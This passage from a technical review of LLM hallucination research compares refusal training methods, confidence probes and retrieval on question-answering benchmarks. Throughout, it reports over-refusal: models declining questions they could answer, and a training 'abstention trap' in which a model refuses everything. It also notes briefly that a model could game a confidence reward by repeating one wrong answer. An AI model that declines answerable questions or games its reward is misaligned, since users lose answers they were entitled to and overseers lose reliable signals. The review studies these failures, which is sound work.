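| CASAL | 85.1% | 19.9% | 95.3% | 7.3% |

CASAL barely lowers accuracy on TriviaQA but lowers it by six points on PopQA. A model given preference training keeps nearly all of its accuracy but refuses more often. The researchers detect both correct answers and refusals by searching for phrases, so a reply that contains the right answer and a phrase such as "difficult to identify" counts as both. Accuracy and refusal rates can therefore add up to more than 100 percent, and it is hard to tell whether the six points lost on PopQA became refusals or wrong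 answers.

On TriviaQA, accuracy on known questions fell more when the training and test questions came from different sources, dropping from 95.8 to 90.1 percent. Whether the method's benefits justify that drop depends on how many of the questions the model knows, and Yang and colleagues report how many Llama knows. The estimates below apply CASAL's results from that test, and from a similar one on PopQA, to 100 typical questions from each dataset.

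| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with CASAL, per 100 questions | TriviaQA (web) | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 67.8 | 25.0 |
| Unknown questions | 24.6 | 69.6 |
| Fewer answers to unknown questions | 4.5 | 35.4 |
| Fewer correct answers to known questions | 3.9 | 1.7 |

On PopQA, the model loses fewer than two correct answers while avoiding 35 doubtful ones. On TriviaQA, it loses nearly one correct answer for each doubtful one it avoids, which would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

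Yang and colleagues count any reply to an unknown question as a hallucination unless it contains a phrase of abstention, even if the answer is correct. Since a question can count as unknown when the model answers it correctly three times out of ten, some of the "hallucinations" that CASAL prevents are correct answers. A reply can also decline to answer and still contain a falsehood. When asked for the genre of the song "I Wanna Be a Hippy", the trained model replied in one case that it couldn't find much information, then attributed the song to the Belgian group Technotronic instead of Technohead.

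### Rewarding the choice to decline

Several research groups have tried to limit over-refusal with reinforcement learning. In the version they mostly use, GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to the same question and a grader gives each one a reward r. Training then makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

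Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so declining scores higher on average when p is below one half. The scheme of Kalai and colleagues gives the same rewards when its threshold is 0.5. Across the four question sets, without search, training with these rewards cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1 to 20.5 percent, while right answers fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 percent. R-Tuning did worse on both, with 33.5 percent wrong and 19.9 percent right. With the same rewards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right answers fell further than Llama's, from 22.7 to 18.6 percent.

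Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this reward in *KARL* and got less favourable results. They found that early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and refusals. In such a group a refusal always scores above average, so the model learns to refuse before it has had much chance to find right answers. With small training batches, the model soon refused everything. Every reply in a group then gets the same reward, so all advantages are zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

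Their own method, KARL, makes the reward for declining depend on the other replies in the group. If at least one reply is right, a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and a refusal both earn −1. If none is right, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Training has two stages to avoid the trap. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. In the second, all questions use the full KARL reward.

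Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and also tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that the training did not include.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Natural Questions: right / declined / wrong | BioASQ: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 |
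| TruthRL reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |

After KARL training, the model gives many fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones than before. But it is about 14 points less accurate on Natural Questions and 8 points less accurate on BioASQ than the model rewarded only for right answers. Both stages of training seem to matter. With the KARL reward alone from the start, the model got 36.0 percent of Natural Questions right and declined half of them. Without the second stage, it got 50.6 percent right but 31.4 percent wrong.

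Another approach uses agreement among the model's answers as a measure of confidence. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) has the model write ten answers to each question and mark each one "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups answers that mean the same thing. Answers in a group containing at least half of the ten earn a reward if marked "sure", and all others earn one if marked "unsure". If seven answers name Paris and three name Lyon, the model is rewarded for marking Paris "sure" and Lyon "unsure". A model could exploit this by always repeating the same wrong answer, so An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers.

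Researchers used semantic confidence rewards to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one dataset, ParaRel, and tested it on others, counting "unsure" as declining. On TriviaQA, the share of correct answers fell from 68.4 to 61.7 percent with this method and to 26.3 percent with R-Tuning. On Natural Questions, it fell from 37.1 to 21.7 percent with this method and to 10.8 percent with R-Tuning. Semantic confidence rewards thus led to much less over-refusal than R-Tuning, but the model still lost two fifths of its correct answers on Natural Questions, the harder dataset.

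Other proposals adjust the reward for declining. *TIAR* (2026) sets it to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of the model's attempted answers that are right. Declining is still the better choice only when p̂ is below one half, but the pressure to decline grows as p̂ falls. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that can search, lowers the reward during training when the model refuses too often and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

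### What "unknown" means

These methods all need a criterion for when a model should decline, and most use whether the model happened to produce the right answer.

| Method | When a question counts as unknown |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | The model's single answer is wrong |
| CASAL | At least 7 of 10 answers are wrong |
| KARL | No answer in the current group is right |
| R-Tuning as Wei and colleagues ran it | All 256 answers are wrong |

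If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, the chance of three or fewer right answers in ten is about 65 percent, so CASAL would probably label the question unknown. A test that requires all 256 sampled answers to be wrong would almost never do so. But if the model is right only 1 percent of the time, all 256 answers will be wrong in about 8 percent of cases. The usual sampling settings also exclude the least likely words at each step, so some answers can't appear however many samples the researchers take.

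Some questions that fail all four tests would probably still pass the original-context test of Calderon and colleagues. *REIN* (2026) also notes that its own sampling depends on the model's current behaviour and doesn't show that the knowledge is missing from the weights. Training on labels from such tests may therefore teach a model to decline questions whose answers it has encoded.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that training a model to decline questions can make it decline some that it could have learned to answer. Rewarding only right answers raised Llama's accuracy on BioASQ from 55.8 to 66.0 percent, although the training questions came from a different dataset. The model probably held many of these biomedical answers already and became better at producing them, though some of the gain may come from lucky guesses or clearer wording. Trained with the TruthRL reward instead,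 the same model got 39.0 percent right and 4.0 percent wrong, and declined the other 57.0 percent. Since it answered only 43 percent of the questions, it must have declined at least 66 − 43 = 23 percent of all questions that the other version got right. At least two fifths of its refusals were therefore on questions that the same starting model could learn to get right without studying the answers.

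An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove training questions that may be wrongly labelled as known or unknown to the model. A lucky guess can make an unknown fact look known, and a badly formatted answer can make a known fact look unknown. They train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the model will answer correctly, and keep only the quarter of the training questions on which the probe's prediction is clearest. Their main score combines how well a model keeps its correct answers with how well it declines the questions it used to get wrong. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this score rose from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 on TriviaQA, and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. The gains are modest, perhaps because the probe learns from labels based on single answers. It can remove doubtful cases, but if the model consistently fails to recall a fact,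 the probe will probably classify that fact as clearly unknown.

If a model would be right only one time in ten, "I don't know" is usually the better reply, even if the fact is in its weights. The drawback is that a model trained to decline may do so before anyone tries a different remedy that could have recovered the answer.

The labels cause a different problem for errors despite knowledge. Llama usually gets Greenland's national animal right, so CASAL would count the question as known and train the model to keep answering it. KARL would do the same if even one reply in the group says "polar bear". Training with these labels does not teach the model to decline such questions, so it may well leave errors like "Arctic fox" in place instead of replacing them with "I don't know".

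## Refusal training and confidence checks on confident errors

A model can learn to decline the questions it would get wrong only if its activations or answers differ between those questions and the ones it gets right. For some errors, they differ very little. For example, a model that has often read Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" as readily as it would complete a true sentence about him.

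### Associated and unassociated errors

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call the Chicago answer an associated hallucination, because it comes from a strong but misleading association with the subject of the question. Their contrasting example is "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that knows nothing about Johnston might write "Portland", an answer that owes little to her name. They call this an unassociated hallucination. (They also give "studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct statement about Obama, who in fact taught there and studied elsewhere. The association seems to work on people too.)

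They sorted the errors of two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, in four steps.

1. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into unfinished sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and had each model complete them.
2. They ran each sentence again with attention from the person's name blocked, so that the model could not carry information from the name to the place where it writes the answer.
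3. They measured how far this shifted the model's probabilities for the next word, from P to Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M). Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another.
4. They took the average shift for correct answers as the threshold. Errors with a larger shift counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

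LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so the unassociated group probably includes some errors in which the name played a part.

Associated errors are more common for famous people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1 percent of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. Among those with the most views, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated, so about three in ten errors were associated.

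### Refusal training on each kind

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of each model. One was trained to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors, and the other to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated errors. Both were also trained on 1,000 correct answers they should keep giving. The first LLaMA copy refused 82 percent of new prompts that led to unassociated errors, while the second refused only 33 percent of new prompts that led to associated errors.

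Refusal training on one kind of error did not generalize well to the other. The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 28 percent of the questions that had led to associated errors, and the copy trained on associated errors refused 23.5 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors. The first copy also refused 29.5 percent of the questions LLaMA had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse when LLaMA had made an associated error than when LLaMA had been right.

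This changes the mix of errors that users see. LLaMA originally gave about 29 correct answers, 11 associated errors and 60 unassociated errors per 100 sentences. If the first copy's refusal rates held for all of them and its other answers stayed the same, about 20 correct answers, 8 associated errors and 11 unassociated errors would remain. The model would make far fewer errors, but the share that are associated would rise from 16 to 43 percent.

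### Why associated errors resemble correct answers

Earlier research found that when a model recalls a fact correctly, its early layers build up information about the subject at the subject's name, attention in the middle layers moves that information to the end of the sentence, and the later layers pick out the answer. Cheang and colleagues found that models produce associated errors through the same steps. Disrupting the activations at the name or at the end of the sentence affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. The attention step was bound to look similar, because they had used it to define the categories.

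In unassociated errors, much less information flows from the name. The activations at the end of the sentence stay fairly similar across these errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 in layer 25, compared with about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers (a value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). A model can therefore learn one pattern that covers many unassociated errors, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers.

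The overlap also makes associated errors hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues scored several detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector, LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
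| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe's 0.69 shows the overlap is incomplete. At a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 60 percent of associated errors but also flagged 32 percent of correct answers. Perhaps a model could learn to use this weak signal better than LLaMA did. The 33 percent came from one small training run, a single pass over 2,000 examples, and may not be an upper limit. The experiment also covered only family members and birth dates.

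### A strong association with or without the right fact

An associated error is different from an error despite knowledge. Cheang and colleagues tested how a wrong answer came about, but not whether the model could have given the right one. An error can be associated or unassociated, and in either case the model may or may not know the right answer, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The model holds the right fact | The model does not hold it |
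|---|---|---|
| Associated error | "Chicago" from a model that answers "Honolulu" after a different prompt | "Chicago" from a model that has read about Obama's career but never learned his birthplace |
| Unassociated error | A common first name for someone's father, from a model that usually gives the right name | "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, from a model that knows nothing about her |

A detector might not distinguish between the two Chicago errors, but they call for different remedies. A better prompt might recover "Honolulu" in one case, while the other needs an outside source or a refusal. Training a model to refuse every associated error would apply the same remedy to both. Associated errors mostly concern well-known people, but the model may still not hold the right fact. For example, it may have learned a great deal about an actor but not the name of the actor's mother.

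### Errors despite knowledge made with high certainty

A separate line of research tested for knowledge but not for association. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, asked whether models are ever certain of a wrong answer when they hold the right one. The later *HACK* paper, whose steering results came up earlier, extended the test to more prompts. Simhi and colleagues there took errors despite knowledge that followed ordinary requests for help and measured the model's certainty in three ways:

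- the probability of the first token of its answer;
- the gap between that probability and the next most probable token's;
- semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing.

They set the dividing line between certain and uncertain answers at

T* = the value of t that minimises (errors with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

The threshold for counting an answer as certain was set using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Errors are naturally rarer than correct answers, and using the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold, so more errors would have counted as certain.

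Between 9 and 43 percent of errors despite knowledge counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the figures were 17.6 percent on TriviaQA and 39.6 percent on Natural Questions when certainty was measured by the first token's probability, and 11.2 and 20.0 percent when it was measured by semantic entropy. Instruction training seems to make certainty a worse guide to whether an answer is correct. In one comparison, about a fifth of Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

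Unless certainty separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, some errors will exceed any such threshold, so the percentages mainly measure how imperfect that separation is. They are also percentages of a fairly small group, the errors on questions the model knows. Combining them with Mistral's rates of known questions and of errors on those questions gives roughly 6 errors above the threshold per 1,000 questions in TriviaQA and 11 per 1,000 in Natural Questions.

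Simhi and colleagues argue that these errors are more than noise because many recur when the prompt changes. On Natural Questions, with certainty again measured by probability, high-certainty errors from two groups of prompts overlapped by 26 to 41 percent on average, compared with 5 to 14 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. An error that recurs under a new opening may also recur when an instruction is added, so remedies that rely on a small change of prompt may not fix it.

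But the least certain errors also recur more than random ones. In a comparison of two prompts on Natural Questions, Mistral's most certain errors overlapped by 35 percent and its least certain ones by 29 percent. Much of the recurrence may therefore occur because a model's certainty about a question stays fairly stable across prompts. The gap was wider for the instruction-trained models, so high certainty probably contributes to recurrence in those models.

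### The CM-Score

In *HACK*, the name for a high-certainty error despite knowledge is certainty misalignment, or CM. The CM-Score measures how many of these a remedy deals with. If C is the set of such errors and M is the set of all errors the remedy mitigates, then

CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|

A remedy that catches 50 of 200 confident errors scores 0.25. The strict version of the score includes only errors that all three measures mark as certain, and a looser version includes errors that at least one measure marks as certain.

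Simhi and colleagues compared four approaches on six models. From worst to best on the CM-Score, they were:

1. **Prompting.** One prompt asks the model to reflect on its answer, and another refers it to examples that don't exist, a trick that has improved results on some tasks.
2. **Confidence-based abstention.** The model declines if its sampled answers vary too much or have low probability.
3. **An ordinary probe.** The model declines if a probe in layer 15 predicts an error.
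4. **A probe trained on such cases.** This is the same kind of probe, with high-certainty errors despite knowledge making up 65 percent of its training data.

The specially trained probe beat the existing methods by only 1 to 5 percent. Confidence-based abstention did well on errors in general but much worse on the CM-Score, while the ordinary probe did nearly as well on both.

The weak result for confidence-based abstention partly reflects how the errors were chosen. The researchers selected errors made with high certainty, then tested methods that detect low certainty, using closely related but not identical measures. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors, but as Simhi, Itzhak and their co-authors note, it would also reject the many correct answers that the model gives with low certainty.

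The probe's result is more informative, and it seems to conflict with the finding by Cheang and colleagues that associated errors are hard to detect. One possible reason is that every error in the *HACK* test came from a model that held the right answer. Some trace of "polar bear" might remain in the activations while the model writes "Arctic fox", and a probe could pick that up. A model that holds only the wrong association would leave no such trace. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different questions and different kinds of prompt. Running the six-answer test on the associated errors would be a fairly simple check.

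Confidence checks and probes handle errors by declining to answer, so a model can get a high CM-Score without giving more right answers. Replacing "Arctic fox" with "I don't know", for example, counts as a success. The score also ignores what happens to correct answers, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect 1. Simhi and colleagues therefore report accuracy on correct answers alongside the score.

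### Missing refusals and discarded answers

A model may give a wrong answer when it should have declined, or decline when it would have answered correctly. Reducing one failure often increases the other.

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off for confident errors. They counted an error as confident if the model's confidence was above its average confidence on correct answers, without checking whether the model had learned the right fact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know", and varied the share of these refusals in the training data.

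| Refusals in training data | Confident errors refused | Other errors refused | All questions refused | Refusals on questions not previously answered wrongly, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 43.9% | 16.6% | 6 |
| 30% | 54.5% | 81.6% | 41.2% | 20 |
| 50% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 56.9% | 32 |
| 90% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 93.4% | 65 |

The last column is an estimate. Before this training, the model got about 69 of every 100 questions right and 29 wrong (about 7 of them confidently), and declined the other 2. Nearly all the refusals in that column therefore replace a correct answer. Raising the share of refusals in the training data from 30 to 50 percent prevents about three more wrong answers per 100 questions, only one of them confident, but also loses about 12 correct ones.

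Instructions produce a similar gap without any training. When Xu and colleagues told the same model to reply "I don't know" if it had any doubt, it declined to answer 23.5 percent of the questions that had led to confident errors and 51.6 percent of those that had led to other errors.

Other training can add to the loss of correct answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two orders of training for models that must refuse both harmful requests and questions they can't answer. Doing the safety training first substantially reduced the number of correct answers, whereas doing the knowledge training first preserved them.

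Measuring the two failures separately requires knowing what a model would have answered if it had not refused. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) run a test twice. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and new instructions then require it to answer those questions in the second. Any correct answers in the second pass are ones the refusals had discarded.

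They use the two passes to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to answer it wrongly. The index is high if the model mostly refuses the questions it would get wrong, however many it refuses in total. When the researchers gave five open models more cautious instructions, refusals rose sharply and correct answers fell, but the index changed little on average, though it rose noticeably for one model, Gemma-3-12B. More caution thus mostly replaced wrong answers with needless refusals, without making the models better at choosing what to refuse.

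The two-pass test can still miss knowledge. Pan and colleagues repeat only the questions that the model refused. If the model confidently answers "Arctic fox" in the first pass, they don't ask again, even if it could have answered "polar bear" on a second try. They count the answer as wrong, just as they would if the model had never learned the fact.

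## Retrieving documents for rare and well-known facts

A model that declines to name the land surveyor's birthplace avoids an error but leaves the user without an answer. Retrieval can supply one. A search program, the retriever, finds the passages in a large text collection that best match the question and adds them to the model's prompt. If one of them is a local history that gives the birthplace, the model only has to extract the answer. For a fact the model has already learned, such as Greenland's national animal, retrieval may be unnecessary, and a bad passage can make the answer worse.

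### Rare and popular facts in PopQA

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured both effects in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, which the CASAL experiments later used, by turning about 14,000 facts into questions with fixed templates. The facts are of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how well known the subject is.

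Among ten models tested without documents, the larger ones did better, but mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights got 15 percent right, one with 20 billion got 16 percent, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19 percent. Making models bigger was therefore a poor remedy for missing knowledge of rare facts.

The researchers then added one Wikipedia paragraph to each prompt. When the neural retriever Contriever chose the paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 without documents. Adding the paragraph improved GPT-3 by about 7 percentage points. The gains came mainly from rare subjects, and retrieval helped little or made the answers worse on popular ones.

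GPT-3's 7 points are the difference between 17 errors repaired and 10 correct answers lost per 100 questions.

| GPT-3 on PopQA | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 11% |

Based on these rounded figures, we can estimate that when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, retrieval corrected about 74 percent of GPT-3's errors and made about 7 percent of its correct answers wrong. When the paragraph didn't contain the answer, retrieval corrected about 4 percent of the errors and made about 68 percent of the correct answers wrong.

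The retriever also did worse on the questions GPT-3 got wrong. It found a paragraph containing the answer for only 31 percent of them, compared with about 63 percent of the questions GPT-3 already got right. Subjects that appear rarely in training text probably also have fewer pages for a retriever to find.

### How a document displaces a correct answer

A model's next-word probabilities depend on the whole prompt as well as on its weights. A paragraph that names a town makes the model more likely to answer with that town, whether or not it is correct. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, 2026) suggest that instruction training strengthens this effect by teaching models to favour text that users provide. They also suspect that conflicting fragments make a model less certain of its own answer, and that an irrelevant passage early in a chain of reasoning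 can misdirect the later steps. They did not test these explanations separately.

*RAGStress* (2026) distinguishes misleading documents from unhelpful ones. To answer correctly, a model has to override a misleading document, whereas an unhelpful one contains no competing answer, so the model can still use what it learned in training. GPT-3's heavy losses on PopQA when the paragraph lacked the right answer may mean that many of those paragraphs contained a plausible wrong one, such as the director of another film with the same title.

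*RAGStress* predicted that two models that score similarly without documents could still differ widely in how well they resist misleading ones. But a model can recover the truth from a misleading context only if it could have answered from memory, as *When Context Misleads* (2026) points out. Like steering, training a model to resist bad documents can therefore protect only facts the model has already stored.

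Prompt instructions can also do harm. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a small model that answered about 84 percent of a set of questions correctly without documents. When the prompt supplied three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, the model abstained in all 147 runs. The passages did not contradict what the model had learned in training, but the instruction ruled out using that knowledge.

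Telling a weak model that it can ignore retrieved documents may not be enough to stop them from lowering its accuracy. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) told Qwen2.5-3B to use the documents only if they helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. The model got 12.5 percent of questions right, compared with 12.0 percent when told to answer from the documents and 19.5 percent when given none.

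Misleading text can also make wrong answers harder to notice. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 on questions that each model had already answered correctly without documents. As the share of misleading text grew, both models made more errors and stated them more confidently.

### Documents that do not settle the question

Retrieved passages are often relevant but not enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. If the question is where the surveyor was born, a document saying that his father ran a mill in a certain village is insufficient, because the reader would have to guess that the son was born there. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts, and it agreed with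 human labels in 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. It labeled more than half of the contexts in Musique, a set of questions that require several steps, as insufficient.

Ideally, a model without enough information would abstain, but adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, and for GPT-4o from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

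Part of the drop in refusals may correct over-refusal, since Gemini declined every question when it had no documents, presumably including some it could have answered. The large models also answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the models already knew most of these answers. Some other questions had only two possible answers, and in others the passages supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the rest.

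Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small classifier that combines the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and the system abstained when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent among the questions the system answered.

Sufficient context can be false. A web page that wrongly names the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal would count as sufficient context for that question. The definition deliberately allows this because a system in use has no answer key to check against. As a result, a sufficiency check offers little protection against a document that is clear but wrong.

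### Errors repaired and answers lost

Several experiments from 2026 make it possible to see what retrieval does separately to questions a model gets right and wrong without documents. If k is the share it gets right, r the share of its errors that retrieval repairs, and l the share of its correct answers that retrieval loses, then accuracy changes by

(1 − k) · r − k · l

Retrieval raises accuracy only if k is below r/(r + l). The last column below gives this break-even point, assuming r and l do not change with k.

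| Model and questions | Right without documents | Errors repaired | Correct answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, PopQA | 34% | 26% | 29% | +7 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general questions, ordinary search | 18.5% | 8% | 51% | −3 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passages chosen to contain the answer | 18.5% | 15% | 42% | +4 | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chemistry | 25% | 64% | 12% | +45 | 85% |
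| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, chemistry | 40% | 82% | 3% | +48 | 96% |

The Qwen results come from Pandey, who concludes that models of up to 7 billion weights gain nothing overall from ordinary retrieval because they can't make good use of the retrieved passages. The search results in this test were also poor. The collection held only about 2 percent of English Wikipedia, and the top five passages contained the answer for 16 percent of questions.

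Even the passages chosen to contain the answer may not have been much better. Pandey selected any passage in the collection that included the words of the correct answer, and found one for 76 percent of questions. Ordinary search found the answer in its top 20 passages for only 23 percent. Many of the chosen passages probably included a name or a year by coincidence, without being relevant to the question. Removing the 15 percent that looked least relevant hardly changed the results, but many irrelevant ones may have remained.

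Pandey also compressed the models to save memory and required answers to match the expected wording exactly. Accepting longer or partly matching answers would raise the repair rate with the chosen passages from about 15 to 21 percent. The experiment is good evidence that small models are easy to distract, but it probably understates how well they could answer with good documents.

Astaraki and colleagues found a much better balance of repairs to losses with large models. They gave eleven models chemistry questions that needed up to four linked facts, and let each model search in stages. When searching, the models got wrong an average of 6.7 percent of the questions they had answered correctly from memory, ranging from 2.7 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1 percent for Mistral Large. The repair rates in the table follow from these losses and the models' overall accuracy.

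Not all of that improvement came from the documents. GPT-4o got 32 percent of the questions right from memory, 56 percent when it received every passage it needed, and 78 percent when it also had to reason step by step. Searching in stages brought it to 82 percent. Some of the losses may also be due to chance, because a model that guessed correctly once may guess differently the next time, with or without a document. A second run without documents would have shown how often this happens.

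Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, also separated good retrieval from bad. They generated questions from recent Wikipedia articles, gave eight models five documents per question, and counted retrieval as correct if those five included every source used to generate the question. The ranges cover the eight models and exclude questions with false premises.

| Accuracy with documents | Correct retrieval | Incorrect retrieval |
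|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got right without documents | 88–97% | 68–90% |
| Questions the model got wrong without documents | 82–88% | 40–54% |

Good documents corrected most errors and made few correct answers wrong. With documents, GPT-5's accuracy on single-step questions rose from 39 to 84 percent, and Llama-4-Scout's rose from 8 to 74 percent. When retrieval was incorrect, the four reasoning models kept 82 to 90 percent of their correct answers, compared with 68 to 78 percent for the other four models.

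The bottom right cell is suspiciously high, since neither the model nor the documents should have had the answer. Do and colleagues suggest that some of the other documents contained it or helped the model work it out. If so, much of the "incorrect" retrieval was still useful, and the models may be less resistant to truly bad documents than the top row suggests.

### Documents for facts the model already holds

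Retrieval should correct errors a model makes despite having learned the fact, as well as errors caused by missing knowledge, because the model can use a retrieved fact in either case. A page that names the polar bear should correct "Arctic fox" just as well as a local history corrects the surveyor's birthplace. The simplest way to match remedies to errors, using retrieval only for missing knowledge and something else for the other errors, would leave out this use.

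The evidence supports this, though none of the experiments in the last two tables isolates errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. In these experiments, a question counts as unknown after a single wrong answer, so the errors that retrieval fixed include both this kind and errors from missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two, and in their test outside knowledge helped more with the errors that rephrasing could also fix.

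Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, provide indirect support. They trained models of various sizes from scratch, which let them control each model's training text. They compared retrieval from new documents with retrieval from documents already in that text. In the larger models they compared, which had at most 3 billion weights, the familiar documents gave 72 to 92 percent of the benefit of new ones. Models don't learn every fact in their training text, so some of this benefit must still come from supplying facts they hadn't learned. But the result would be hard to explain if retrieval helped only with information absent from the training text.

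The case against retrieval for well-known facts therefore rests on the extra resources it needs and the risk of losing correct answers. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), which argues for putting facts into the weights instead, notes that a retrieval system needs more storage, memory and computation, and takes longer to answer. The risk depends heavily on the model. With retrieval, GPT-3 lost 29 percent of its correct answers on PopQA, which is a good reason not to search for a fact it already has. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 3 percent on the chemistry questions. At that rate, and with search results of similar quality, a developer might reasonably retrieve for everything and worry mainly about the extra resources and time.

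### Deciding when to retrieve

Adaptive retrieval is meant to reduce the cost and risk of retrieval by searching only for some questions. Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each type of fact, using a sample of questions with known answers to find the number of page views below which retrieval improved results. For new questions, the system retrieved documents only if the subject's page views fell below the threshold.

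With adaptive retrieval using BM25, a keyword-matching retriever, GPT-3 needed documents for only 40 percent of PopQA questions. Adaptive retrieval could also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. The most accurate version combined Contriever, which retrieves outside documents, with GenRead, in which the model writes a background passage from its stored knowledge. Its accuracy was 46.5 percent, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights benefited much less from adaptive retrieval, because retrieving documents was better for almost every question they were asked.

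At least one of GPT-3's two answers, its own or the one with a Contriever paragraph, was right for 51 of every 100 questions (24 + 17 + 10), so choosing perfectly between them would have given 51 percent accuracy. The other 49 questions needed a better document or another remedy.

Popularity is a weak guide to what a model knows. It correlated with correct answers at only about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. For some types of fact, such as a subject's country, accuracy hardly varied with popularity, probably because the models could often guess the answer from a name. Page views, used to measure popularity, also change over time and, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge, may not reflect how often people write about a subject.

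A more basic problem is that page views measure the popularity of a question's subject, not of the fact being asked about. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B got 48 percent of its answers wrong even for the people with the most page views, and a system that skipped retrieval for famous people would not correct those errors. Separate thresholds for each type of fact help, but they still treat two equally famous actors the same. Low page views can also mislead, because a model may have encoded a rare fact that it can recall only after some reasoning.

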